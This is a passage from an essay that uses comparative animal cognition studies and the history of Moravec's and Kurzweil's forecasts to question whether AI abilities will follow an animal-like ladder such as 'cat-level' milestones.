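Ravens matched chimpanzees, whose brains are about 25 times as large, and jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. All three species tested from the crow genus beat dogs by at least 12 points, although LeCun's fifth phase puts dogs and crows on the same level. Even within the dog family, scores didn't follow brain size, since coyotes scored well above wolves.

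Among birds alone, species with larger brains did tend to do better. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, concluded that brain size influences performance on this task within a group of related animals but cannot explain the differences between groups. She thought the number of neurons might explain them. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and more of them are in the forebrain. This makes the difference between ravens and chimpanzees smaller than brain size alone would suggest, but it is still large. If neurons in primates increase roughly in line with brain size, a raven has about as many as a primate with a brain of 30 cm³, which is less than a tenth as many as a chimpanzee has.

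Parrots were a good test of this idea, because they have as many neurons as crows and do well on many other problems. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues tested 38 parrots from four species in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor* (2017). The species averages ranged from 33 percent for blue-headed macaws to 59 percent for great green macaws, compared with 96 percent for the crows, ravens and jackdaws together.

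Great tits don't fit the order either, because they score high despite having small brains. These songbirds weigh about 18 grams, and their brains are about 3 percent of the size of a raven's. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) tested 33 wild-caught birds in three groups. Birds that had spent two days with a transparent cylinder in their cage scored 80 percent, about the same as rhesus macaques. Birds that had lived with a flat transparent wall did no better than birds with no such experience, and those two groups together averaged 61 percent. Two days with the cylinder therefore raised scores by 19 points, almost as much as the gap between chimpanzees and rhesus macaques in the table.

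### Does the cylinder measure self-control?

The parrots' mistakes suggest another reason for doubt. Great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth trial, so their average mostly reflects how long they took to learn. In later trials they still sometimes touched the tube, but away from the food, as if they were exploring it or bored. When the experimenters counted only touches aimed at the food as failures, the species' score rose from 59 to 77 percent. The scores of African greys and blue-headed macaws barely changed, but those birds were all about a year old and may not have finished developing. An animal can also fail because it doesn't apply what it learned with the opaque tube to the transparent one. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore left open whether parrots are bad at stopping themselves or the task measures this ability poorly.

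Even a perfect score on the cylinder test would not show self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The test offers only one reward, and the animal can have it at once by taking the right route. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, welcomed MacLean's very large dataset but denied that it revealed how self-control evolved. Parrots can pass tests that require waiting for a better reward, so their poor scores on the cylinder test would be a bad guide to self-control in general.

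In MacLean's other task, an animal repeatedly finds food under one cup, then sees the experimenter move it to another, and has to search in the new place. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reports that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance, and that the link between brain size and inhibition was significant only among them. So a relationship that seemed to hold across 36 species may hold only among monkeys and apes. The task is weak evidence for this conclusion too, because each animal had a single trial and nine of the species never took it. MacLean's team also counted a search under the middle cup as a failure of inhibition, although food had never been there and so the animal had no habit of looking there to resist.

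Brain size still doesn't work as a universal scale. If the cylinder task is valid, crows equal apes with brains a small fraction of the size. If it isn't, the apes' high scores aren't evidence of a general ability either.

### When every species takes the same tests

Deaner's 85 percent came from many separate studies, which often used different procedures for different species. Amici and colleagues instead analysed results from 99 animals that had taken comparable tests. The animals were chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchin monkeys and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks covered four areas: inhibition, memory, keeping track of food while cups changed places, and pulling whichever cloth or string would bring the food closer.

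Amici and her colleagues then estimated how much of the variation came from a species being better or worse at everything, and how much came from it being unusually good or bad in one area. Each accounted for 17 percent, or about half of what the analysis could explain. Differences between individuals explained almost none of the variation. The remaining 66 percent was error, which is not surprising because animals had only one to three trials on many tasks. When the researchers used ranks, as Deaner had, and based them on species averages, the general share was 24 percent and the specific share was 32 percent.

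Some species' specific strengths were large enough to change how the species ranked. Spider monkeys did much better than the other six species on the tasks with cloths and strings. Orangutans were especially good at inhibition, while chimpanzees and bonobos followed the moving cups better than any of the monkeys. Overall, the great apes did not outperform the monkeys.

Amici's general factor may have been so much smaller than Deaner's for several reasons. His data included lemurs, whereas all seven of Amici's species come from the upper part of his ranking, and a narrow range usually makes a general factor harder to see. Amici and her colleagues doubted this explanation, arguing that more similar species might just as well make the factor look larger. Deaner also included tool use, at which apes excel, and almost nothing on inhibition. Few genera in his data had taken tests in every area,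 so many reversals could have gone unnoticed. The two results are compatible if a general factor separates apes from lemurs fairly well but doesn't help much in predicting which of two apes or monkeys will do better on a given task.

Different people tested different species, and four of the six experimenters worked in only one area, so some apparent strengths could be due to differences between experimenters. However, Amici tested all three monkey species herself, and an analysis of those species alone gave a similar specific share, 13 percent.

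### The lemur study

If primate species differ in a general ability, the difference should be clearest in lemurs, which are at the bottom of the primate rankings and have much smaller brains than apes. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave three lemur species the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that Esther Herrmann and her colleagues designed to compare children with apes. Ten tasks concern the physical world and involve remembering where food is, tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities, and working out causes or using tools. The other six are social and include learning from a demonstration, following a person's gaze and understanding what a person is trying to reach.

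Herrmann had already found that children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks and better on the social ones.

Fichtel and her colleagues tested up to 27 ring-tailed lemurs, 16 mouse lemurs and 13 ruffed lemurs. They kept the original procedures, changing only the size of the objects, and compared the results with earlier ones from 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans, 5 baboons and up to 13 long-tailed macaques. In the physical domain, chimpanzees outscored all three lemur species and orangutans outscored two. The monkeys' advantage was narrower and came from baboons doing better on the spatial tasks. In the social domain, the seven species did not differ significantly, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's.

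On the tasks meant to show an understanding of other minds, both apes did worse than some monkeys and lemurs. Most of this difference came from one task, in which a person repeatedly reached for the cup that hid the food. A lemur could succeed by choosing whichever cup was near the moving hand, without understanding what the person wanted. It is still odd that the apes did not use the same cue.

Other tasks in the battery have the opposite problem. Only chimpanzees, orangutans and one ring-tailed lemur raked in food with a stick, which takes a precise grip that lemurs lack. Without that task, the only significant difference between apes and the other species on the causal problems was that chimpanzees did better than mouse lemurs. No lemur learned from the demonstration, but a human gave it. Fichtel and colleagues do not claim that lemurs are as clever as apes. Some of the tests may be too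 easy or too hard to separate the species, and with only five baboons the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The battery also gives mixed results for birds. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reported that ravens did about as well as great apes in both the physical and social domains. Four species of parrot failed, but they may just have guessed, since a guess between two cups is rewarded half the time.

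### A partial order

A partial order is a ranking in which some pairs can't be compared, because each member is better than the other at something. The lemur study gives an example. Its battery divides 16 tasks into six groups, and we can rank one species above another if the first does significantly better in at least one group and worse in none. By this rule, chimpanzees rank above mouse lemurs but not above ring-tailed lemurs. Chimpanzees did better than ring-tailed lemurs on space, quantities, causes and social learning, but worse on tasks about other minds.

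The seven species make 21 pairs. About a dozen have a definite order, four cannot be ordered because each species beats the other on some measure, and the rest show no significant difference. All four reversals depend on the tasks about other minds, so they may disappear if the reaching-hand task is invalid. Amici's reversals are harder to dismiss, because they occur in several areas and her tasks required no special manual skill.

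Even the definite comparisons do not sort the species into clear levels. Baboons rank above orangutans, which few people would expect. Baboons also rank above ring-tailed lemurs, yet macaques are indistinguishable from both. Larger samples might resolve this, or they might reveal more pairs in which each species does better than the other on some tests.

There is thus reasonable evidence that related animals can be ranked to some extent by general ability, especially at the extremes. For example, an ape would probably do better than a lemur on a new physical problem. The ranking is unreliable between species that are close together in it, and it largely fails between mammals and birds. A machine that matched one species on average could therefore still be far behind it in one area and far ahead in another.

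Deaner, Reader and van Schaik all studied primates, so their general factors and brain-size results don't cover the rats, cats, dogs, crows and parrots in LeCun's examples. Cats and dogs are both carnivores, but rats belong to a different order of mammals. Ranking any of the three against a crow or a parrot means comparing mammals with birds, and brain size failed to predict performance between the two groups.

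## What would an ordered ladder look like in data, and why would AI follow one?

In a total order, unlike the partial order among Fichtel's primates, every pair has a definite ranking. Adding up scores produces a total order even when the strengths differ, as in a decathlon, where athletes excel at different events. But you can't tell from a decathlete's total whether he can pole-vault, and the ladder argument depends on that kind of information. Calling a machine "cat-level" helps a safety tester only if she can infer from the label what the machine can do and, above all, what it can't do yet.

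A Guttman scale would let her do that. It is a set of tasks ordered so that whoever passes a harder one also passes every easier one. Suppose addition, subtraction and multiplication form such a scale, in that order. A child who passes two of the three must have passed addition and subtraction and failed multiplication, so you can work out every result from the total. With *n* tasks there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of passes and failures, but only *n* + 1 fit the scale. For four tasks that is 5 patterns out of 16, and for thirteen it is 14 out of 8,192.

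A single learner that never loses an ability produces a perfect scale whatever order its abilities came in, because each new set of passed tests includes all the earlier ones. A ladder requires different learners to acquire the same abilities in the same order. If "cat-level" refers to a ranking of species, the order in AI also has to match the order among animals.

### Measuring the fit

Real data rarely fit a Guttman scale perfectly, so researchers count errors, which are passes and failures that depart from the pattern expected for a subject's total. They then calculate the coefficient of reproducibility:

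1 − errors / (tasks × subjects)

A perfect scale scores 1, and the customary minimum is 0.90. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) attributes this minimum to Louis Guttman, after whom the scale is named.

The lemur results of Fichtel and colleagues make a small worked example. Treat each species as one subject, and count a task as passed if the species' average score was significantly above chance. Thirteen of the 16 tasks have a chance level or a similar baseline. All three species passed eight of these and failed one, which was following a person's gaze. The other four tasks separate the species (average scores are in percent):

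| Species | Object permanence (chance 33) | Transposition (chance 33) | Noise (chance 50) | Pointing cups (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruffed lemurs | Pass (47.9) | Fail (40.2) | Pass (63.5) | Fail (53.9) |
| Ring-tailed lemurs | Fail (38.3) | Pass (42.2) | Pass (59.3) | Fail (55.1) |
| Mouse lemurs | Fail (42.1) | Pass (41.2) | Fail (50.0) | Pass (68.3) |

The first two tasks involve keeping track of hidden food. In transposition, the food is under a cup that swaps places with another. In the noise task, the animal has to work out from a sound where the food is. The pointing cups task tests communication with a person.

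Each species passed two of the four tasks, but no two species passed the same pair. Transposition and noise were the easiest tasks, with two species passing each. In an ordered scale, a species that passed only two tasks would have passed those two. Ring-tailed lemurs fit this pattern. Ruffed lemurs failed transposition but passed object permanence, which counts as two errors. Mouse lemurs failed noise but passed pointing cups, which adds two more. With 4 errors in 12 responses, the coefficient is 0.67, far too low for a scale.

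Adding the nine tasks on which the species did not differ raises the number of responses to 39 without adding errors, so the coefficient rises to 1 − 4/39, or about 0.90, although the lemurs' results are no more orderly than before. Guttman counted errors more leniently, arranging subjects and tasks to keep the number of errors as low as possible. His method finds only two errors here, so the coefficient is 0.83 for four tasks and 0.95 for thirteen. A set of tasks can therefore look like a ladder because most of them are too easy or too hard to distinguish the subjects.

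*Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, from California State University, Northridge, shows how to correct for this. The correction compares the scale with guessing that every species had the more common result on each task. For the lemurs, this guess is right 8 times out of 12, or 35 times out of 39 with the longer battery. The scale, with four errors, is right exactly as often. The coefficient of scalability is the scale's improvement over such guessing, divided by the largest improvement possible, so it is zero for both batteries. Even with Guttman's lenient count it is 0.5, below the minimum of 0.60 that researchers usually want.

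The example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about lemurs, because it covers only three species and several results are close to the significance threshold of *p* = 0.05. Ruffed lemurs failed transposition (*p* = 0.052), and ring-tailed lemurs failed pointing cups (*p* = 0.050). Mouse lemurs failed object permanence (*p* = 0.074), although they scored slightly higher on it than on transposition, which they passed. If ruffed lemurs had passed transposition, they would rank above ring-tailed lemurs, because they would have passed every task that ring-tailed lemurs did and one more. But if all three near misses had been passes, no species would have passed everything that another did, which is also true of the actual results.

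The contrast between mouse lemurs and ruffed lemurs is less fragile, because mouse lemurs scored 13 points lower on the noise task and 14 points higher on the pointing cups task. But Fichtel and her colleagues found no significant difference in average performance among the three species, so some of the disorder may be due to chance.

A wide range of ability among the subjects can also produce a high coefficient, according to simulations by Linacre. So a sample ranging from goldfish to chimpanzees might reach 0.90 even if rats, cats and dogs were in no order. The ladder argument is about neighbours like these, so a test should compare them directly.

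### What makes an order hold

An order found in one group of subjects may be an accident of that group. There is more reason to expect it elsewhere if each ability is a prerequisite of the next. Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, used this idea to build a hierarchy of learning for all animals. He took its lower levels from the psychologist Robert Gagné and the upper three from logic:

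| Level | What the animal can learn |
|---|---|
| 1. Habituation | To respond less to a stimulus that keeps recurring |
| 2. Signal learning | A general response to a signal, as in Pavlov's experiments |
| 3. Stimulus–response learning | A precise response to a particular stimulus |
| 4. Chaining | A series of such responses |
| 5. Concurrent discriminations | Several different responses to different stimuli at the same time |
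| 6. Class concepts | To recognise new examples of a class, such as trees, or the odd one out |
| 7. Relational concepts | "A and B", "A or B", "if A, then B" |
| 8. Biconditional concepts | "A if and only if B" |

The top levels depend most clearly on lower ones. An animal can't respond correctly to "A and B" unless it recognises A and B, and "A if and only if B" combines "if A, then B" with "if B, then A". The dependence is less certain lower down. Thomas called his placement of habituation tentative, and Bailey, McDaniel and Thomas (2007), in *Approaches to the study of higher cognitive functions related to creativity*, still doubted whether level 3 requires level 2, or level 5 requires level 4.

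A prerequisite also doesn't guarantee the ability that builds on it. Harlow believed that all concepts grow out of learning sets. Bailey and her colleagues describe rats that acquired a strong learning set but not the concept of oddity, although the procedure might have taught them both.

The hierarchy ranks species only coarsely. By 1980, some fish, reptiles, birds and mammals had succeeded at level 5, and some monkeys and apes at level 7. Apparently nobody had tested animals at level 8. Thomas knew of no conclusive evidence that any animal other than a primate could learn a relative concept such as oddity, but he blamed the design of the experiments and did not conclude that the animals were incapable of it.

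Thomas proposed adding decimals to distinguish animals within a level. A species that could learn a chain of 12 responses, but nothing at level 5, would score 4.12. Contextual variables, such as the sense a test relies on, are a problem here too. Horses and elephants have learned 20 pairs of visual discriminations at once and rats only eight, but Bailey and her colleagues suspect that rats might do as well if the problems used smells.

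Thomas also thought that an animal capable of level 8 would probably fail some complicated level 7 tasks. If so, even a logically sound hierarchy produces a Guttman scale only when the tasks at each level are about equally simple.

### Object permanence

Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children develop it in six stages during their first two years. In the first two stages, an infant learns to notice objects and follow their movements. At stage 3 it can retrieve a partly hidden object, and at stage 4 a completely hidden one. At stage 5 it can find an object that someone has moved from one hiding place to another in full view, and at stage 6 one that moved while out of sight.

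Young ravens go through the later stages in the same order. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reports that they reach stage 3 at 47 days old, stage 4 at 54, stage 5 at 89 and stage 6 at around 110. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* cites a comparison of early development in two bird and eleven mammal species, which found a broadly similar pattern across them, although ravens developed much faster. That comparison was only qualitative. *Object Permanence in Orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus), Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), and Children* (2001) reported that movements in full view were easier to follow than hidden ones, and single movements easier than double ones.

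This is about as good a case of an ordered ladder as the animal research offers. The order holds because working out where a hidden object has gone requires first being able to represent an object that is out of sight.

Test results can still violate the order. In *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)*, Cornero and Clayton (2024) gave adult rooks a standard series of tasks based on Piaget's stages. One bird, Connelly, never passed the task with two alternating hiding places, choosing correctly on only 55 percent of more than 120 trials. He then passed the next task, which had three hiding places, with 11 correct choices out of 12. He had kept developing a preference for one side, which probably hid an ability he already had.

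Some species also seem to skip a step. Children at stage 4 often make the "A-not-B error", in which they keep searching where they found an object before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Ravens and carrion crows make this error at first, but Cornero and Clayton report that magpies and Eurasian jays do not. The error also isn't a simple sign of immaturity. In one experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, all 14 adult New Caledonian crows failed the A-not-B test, which MacLean's team had used to measure self-control. The crows improved after training to follow food in a human hand, but not after training in self-control.

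The stages are a poor way to rank species because so many species reach the top one, stage 6. Great apes, parrots and most tested crow species show at least some success at it, and so do hornbills, according to *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks*. Humans don't do best on every task, either. In *Tracking the displacement of objects*, Barth and Call (2006) gave several displacement tasks to 24 great apes and 24 children aged two and a half. The groups did about equally well on most tasks, but the apes were better at following food under cups that changed places.

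### When an order does not carry over

When earlier skills aren't strict prerequisites for later ones, an order found in one group of children can fail in another, even though both groups are human. Typical infants acquire certain social skills in a regular sequence. They first help an adult, then complete someone's attempted action or follow a pointing finger to a hidden toy. Next they follow a person's gaze to the toy or cooperate in a simple game with tubes, and finally they cooperate in a game with a trampoline. Ellis, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *The development of early social cognitive skills in neurogenetic syndromes*, report that 73 of 86 typical infants fitted this sequence exactly, as did 19 of 21 autistic children.

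Ellis and her colleagues then tested 59 children with one of three rare genetic syndromes and concluded that the sequence did not hold in any of the three groups. Among 18 children with Rubinstein–Taybi syndrome, for example, seven cooperated in the trampoline game, the hardest task for typical infants, while only one followed a person's gaze. The conclusion was based on an index that corrects for chance, which was between 0.11 and 0.41, below the usual minimum of 0.50. The coefficient of reproducibility was at least 0.93 in each group, which by itself would suggest that the sequence held.

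The groups were small, and about three-quarters of the children still fitted the original sequence. But the study shows that the usual order of these skills is not logically necessary, because a child can acquire the last skill without some of the skills that normally come before it.

### What would impose an order on AI?

Evolution modifies the bodies and brains that animals inherit, and every version has to survive. An animal must move around and find food whatever else it can do, so some abilities have to come before others. Abilities may also appear in a common order if each mental device depends on earlier ones, a possibility Macphail raised in defence of evolutionary grades.

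Developers train language models on text written by people. Those people learned to find hidden objects as infants, long before they could write about chemistry or write computer programs, but a model can learn from their writing and code without going through the same stages. It also doesn't have to find food, as an animal does. The order in which its abilities appear will depend on what the text contains, how easily the model can learn it and what further training the developers choose. There is no obvious reason for that order to match the one in which abilities evolved in animals or develop in children.

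Logical prerequisites apply to machines, so a system that reliably handles "if and only if" must be able to handle "if". But this supports the ladder argument only if the abilities of rats and cats are prerequisites of the dangerous ones. To break into a computer network, a system presumably needs to understand software and keep track of a plan with many steps, but it probably doesn't need to be able to find food under a cup. Testing for the prerequisites of such an attack would therefore give better early warning than testing for the abilities of rats and cats.

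The case for an animal-like order is stronger for the machines LeCun wants to build, which would learn by watching the world. Such a machine may well have to represent hidden objects before it can predict where they will reappear. That would make object permanence a reasonable milestone for its understanding of the physical world. But training on text could still give it abilities that do not depend on the animal ones.

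The animal research can't settle whether AI will follow an ordered ladder. Lemurs, ravens and dogs come from separate lineages with different ways of life, whereas a company's successive models may share one design and much of their training data. Each model might therefore do everything its predecessor did and more, which would make a ladder even if no two species could be ranked. If rats, cats and dogs did form a perfect Guttman scale, the cause might be something about growing up in an animal's body, and then there would be no reason to expect the same order in a machine without one.

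The animal research shows that we can't assume a level named after a species refers to one set of abilities. Each of the three lemur species passed ten of the thirteen tasks, but no two passed the same ten. A machine could match their total by passing any of 286 combinations of ten tasks. For "lemur-level" or "cat-level" to be a usable milestone, the machine's makers would have to say which tasks they mean and show that passing them has some connection with the danger they are worried about.

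## How have earlier forecasts that used animals as steps turned out?

Researchers before LeCun also used animals as milestones for machines and gave dates for reaching them. Enough of those dates have passed for us to check the forecasts. They usually claim that computers will match the processing power of some animal's brain by a certain year, and that machines will then do what the animal does. The claim about processing power has held up much better.

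### Moravec's four generations

The most detailed timetable came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he described four generations of general-purpose robots, about a decade apart. By the time he wrote *Robots, After All* (2003), he had moved all four back:

| Generation | Dates given in 1991 | Dates given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
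| Reptile | 2000–2010 | Perhaps by 2020 |
| Small mammal | 2010–2020 | By about 2033 |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | By about 2043 |
| Human | 2030–2040 | By about 2053 |

Moravec explained the differences between his generations of robots with the example of a robot that bangs its elbow while making beef Stroganoff. A reptile-like robot follows a fixed program, so it keeps banging its elbow until someone rewrites the program. A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step and gradually stops using the ones that lead to collisions. The monkey-like robot first rehearses the whole meal in a simulation of the kitchen. The last generation adds a reasoning program to the simulator.

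He expected this order because natural intelligence evolved "in small steps through a chain of viable organisms", and he thought engineers could follow the same path. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he matched existing robots with living things. Two-valve "tortoises" from around 1950 behaved like bacteria, and a cart that took five hours to cover 30 metres in 1980 performed about as well as a slug. He also calculated that the memory of large computers grew as much in a decade as the largest nervous systems had in a hundred million years, so machines were repeating evolution about ten million times faster.

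This comparison doesn't fit Moravec's timetable, which spaces the steps evenly. Small primates appeared soon after the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago, so at his rate machines would go from small primate to human in six or seven years. The steps get shorter as machines approach human level, when safety testers would most want time.

The dates for the first two generations in the 1991 timetable passed without such robots. The revised date for the first generation, 2020, also passed without anyone selling a robot that could do "almost any simple chore". Moravec's narrower predictions about two kinds of robot vacuum cleaner did better, and both kinds are now ordinary products. In his October 2000 slides, *Robots*, he expected small ones around 2005 and ones that would map a home and recharge themselves by 2010.

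The techniques did not arrive in his order either. Engineers now commonly train walking robots by rewarding them in simulation, which combines the methods of his second and third generations. They often do this to teach robots to cross rough ground or climb stairs, which he had expected the first generation to do.

### Brooks's insects and Kirsh's objection

Rodney Brooks, whose sequence of increasingly hostile machines Schneier borrowed, had a programme for building animal-like robots from the bottom up. Around 1990 he thought AI researchers had started at the wrong end, with reasoning. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he argued that the design of computers had shaped researchers' idea of thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different.

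Brooks wanted to build complete creatures at the level of an insect and then improve them. His robots used layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors directly to motors, with no central model of the world. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, and another might make it wander. Engineers tested each layer in the real world before adding the next, much as LeCun proposes to test guardrails.

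In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) doubted that this path would lead to human intelligence. He accepted that a creature can do a startling amount without reasoning if its senses respond to the right features around it. But he argued that it can do only so much without concepts, because some kinds of perception, learning and control need internal representations or are much easier with them. An insect can follow a scent that is in the air, but someone planning a trip to a shop that may be closed has to think about something they can't currently sense.

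If Kirsh was right, adding more insect-like layers would never produce a human-like mind, because a later step needs a mechanism that the earlier ones lack. This is less of a problem for LeCun, because he wants world models and planning in his machines from the start. A cat-level system built that way would already have the representations that Kirsh thought necessary. Kirsh's objection does apply to anyone who concludes that because a method matched one animal, it will match the next.

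Brooks's programme succeeded at the lowest animal level. He co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner was on sale for $200 by 2003. But in 1993 he skipped the reptile and small-mammal levels and started work on Cog, a robot with a human-like upper body, which never came near human abilities. Brooks later wrote that human-level AI is probably just very hard and may take a hundred years or more.

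### From brain tissue to computing power

Moravec's dates depended on a conversion between brains and computers. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had written software that did a similar job for robots. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A human retina reports on about a million small regions of an image, about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections of edges or movement per second.
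2. A robot vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams, which gives 50,000 MIPS per gram of nerve tissue.
4. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams and so needs 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

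He called the step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation". It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per gram as the retina, and that programs for memory or planning would be as efficient as his programs for vision.

Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, according to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and computers and arrived at about one trillion operations per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got ten trillion. He reached 100 trillion by scaling by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

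If computing power for a given price doubles every year, as Moravec believed it did in the 1990s, a hundredfold increase in the computing power required delays the forecast date by less than seven years. Forecasters could therefore be very unsure about the brain and still give fairly precise dates.

The animal labels were looser than the calculation suggests. In 2003 Moravec gave his "mouselike" robot 300,000 MIPS, but by his conversion a mouse's brain, at about 0.4 grams, needs only 20,000. He may have been allowing for inefficient programs, in which case "mouselike" describes how he hoped the robot would behave rather than the computing power of a mouse's brain.

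### The hardware mostly arrived

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform ten trillion operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech, a US university, built one in 2004 for about $6 million. *Hans Moravec*, a page on AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique of such forecasts, describes the prediction of processing power as almost exactly right. It also states that Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, but his date was for the hardware.

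Moravec later predicted, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, can do about 83 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations per second. These operations aren't quite the same as Moravec's instructions, but the prediction was close.

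The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind. His charts show how much computing power $1,000 can buy over time, with the levels of insect, mouse and human brains marked along the curve. Piekniewski reads the insect date as 2001 in *Singularity missed* (2024). Kurzweil put the date for matching a human brain at around 2023 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). His formula for the growth of computing gives about 2012 for a mouse, if we scale down his estimate of the human brain's computing power by brain weight.

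Kurzweil's figure for the human brain was much higher than Moravec's. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The 2022 graphics card is about 240 times slower than Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. He assumed the less demanding kind of calculation that neural networks use, so it is fairer to count the card's low-precision arithmetic, which runs at about 660 trillion operations per second and is still about 30 times too slow. His hardware date was therefore too early by his own estimate, though it would have been roughly right by Moravec's.

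Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said that the organisation and content of the software mattered as well. Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine* gives 2029 as his date for the software. He expected researchers to get much of the software by scanning brains and copying their design, which is not how developers built today's language models.

Moravec tied his forecast to cheap hardware because he reasoned that nobody would use a $20 million computer to do the work of one person. Grace (2015) points out that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times as much. So a human-like machine would have been worth building at several hundred thousand dollars, well before it reached the price of a home computer. If computing power had been the only obstacle, the abilities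 should have come earlier than Moravec expected, not later.

### The abilities did not follow in order

Moravec had evidence against an animal-like order in 1996. A program called EQP took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer to prove an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec's scale puts a housefly at 100 MIPS, so anyone using it to predict what the computer could do would have expected the computer to be less capable than a housefly.

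This did not surprise Moravec. He compared computer progress to water rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand–eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The pattern is now called Moravec's paradox: what people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. His animal sequence applied only to robots that had to act in the physical world. He expected reasoning programs to develop separately and to be superhuman by the time engineers combined them with a robot.

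He wrote in his 1999 Scientific American article *Rise of the Robots* that if he was wrong to see computing power as the main obstacle, people would eventually find animal or human skills that robots could not match even with enough computing power for the whole brain. A rat's brain weighs about two grams, so matching it would take 100,000 MIPS. The graphics card from 2022 has about 800 times that, yet no robot has the full range of a rat's skills. Computing power equal to an animal's therefore doesn't bring the animal's skills with it, but computers may still be able to do everything brains can, since better training, sensors or bodies might close the gap.

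Piekniewski goes further, arguing that by 2024 insect-level AI was at least 23 years behind Kurzweil's forecast. A bee can fly for miles over unfamiliar ground, find the right kind of flower and return to its hive, but he says the drones in Ukraine that would have benefited most from this ability were still under remote control that year. He concludes that we shouldn't expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s.

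Piekniewski's example is weaker than he suggests, since an army may want a person to choose the target even if a drone could do it. His conclusion is a larger problem, because a delay at the insect stage delays the human stage only if machines must reach the insect stage first. He rejects Kurzweil's dates but accepts the order of the stages, which is the assumption that most needs evidence.

According to *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in April 2016 that the London AI company, which Google owns, aimed to build "An AI that can do everything a rat can do". DeepMind later worked with Harvard researchers on a virtual rat, a neural network that moves a simulated body much as a real rat moves, but this is a small part of what a rat can do. Meanwhile, before reaching its rat-level goal, the company developed language models that write essays and computer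 programs.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who did early work on neural networks with memory, also expected animals to come first. In April 2017 he said that AI had not yet reached the level of a small animal such as a crow, or of a monkey (Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*). He has argued that human-level AI might follow animal-level AI within years or decades, because evolution took billions of years to produce clever animals and only a few million more to produce humans.

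Nobody can score this forecast yet because researchers have not agreed that any machine has reached the level of a crow. But it shows that someone can accept LeCun's order and still doubt that the levels will be far enough apart in time for safety testing.

### Why brain size is a poor ruler

An error in Moravec's figure for computing power per gram would shift the dates for all the animals in the same direction but not change their order. A mistake about what to measure is more serious because it can change the order.

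Moravec's conversion ranks animals by brain size, which doesn't always predict how they perform on cognitive tests. A cubic centimetre of brain weighs about a gram, so the conversion gives a raven about 725,000 MIPS, a dog 4.4 million and a chimpanzee 18 million. By this measure, a machine would pass the raven long before the dog. But ravens matched chimpanzees and beat dogs on the transparent-cylinder task.

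In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and his colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows and ravens. As Chappell describes, they used isotropic fractionation, in which the researcher breaks brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counts the neurons in a small sample and multiplies to estimate the total. Bird neurons were smaller and much more tightly packed than those of mammals. Some parrots and crows had at least as many forebrain neurons as primates with much larger brains.

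Songbirds have twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and primates have more than other mammals with equally large brains, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. A dog's brain is six times as heavy as a raven's, so it has less than three times as many neurons. Moravec switched from neurons to volume in the 1990s, which changed his date for a human-like machine by a few years. For a raven-like machine, the switch also changed which animals would come before it.

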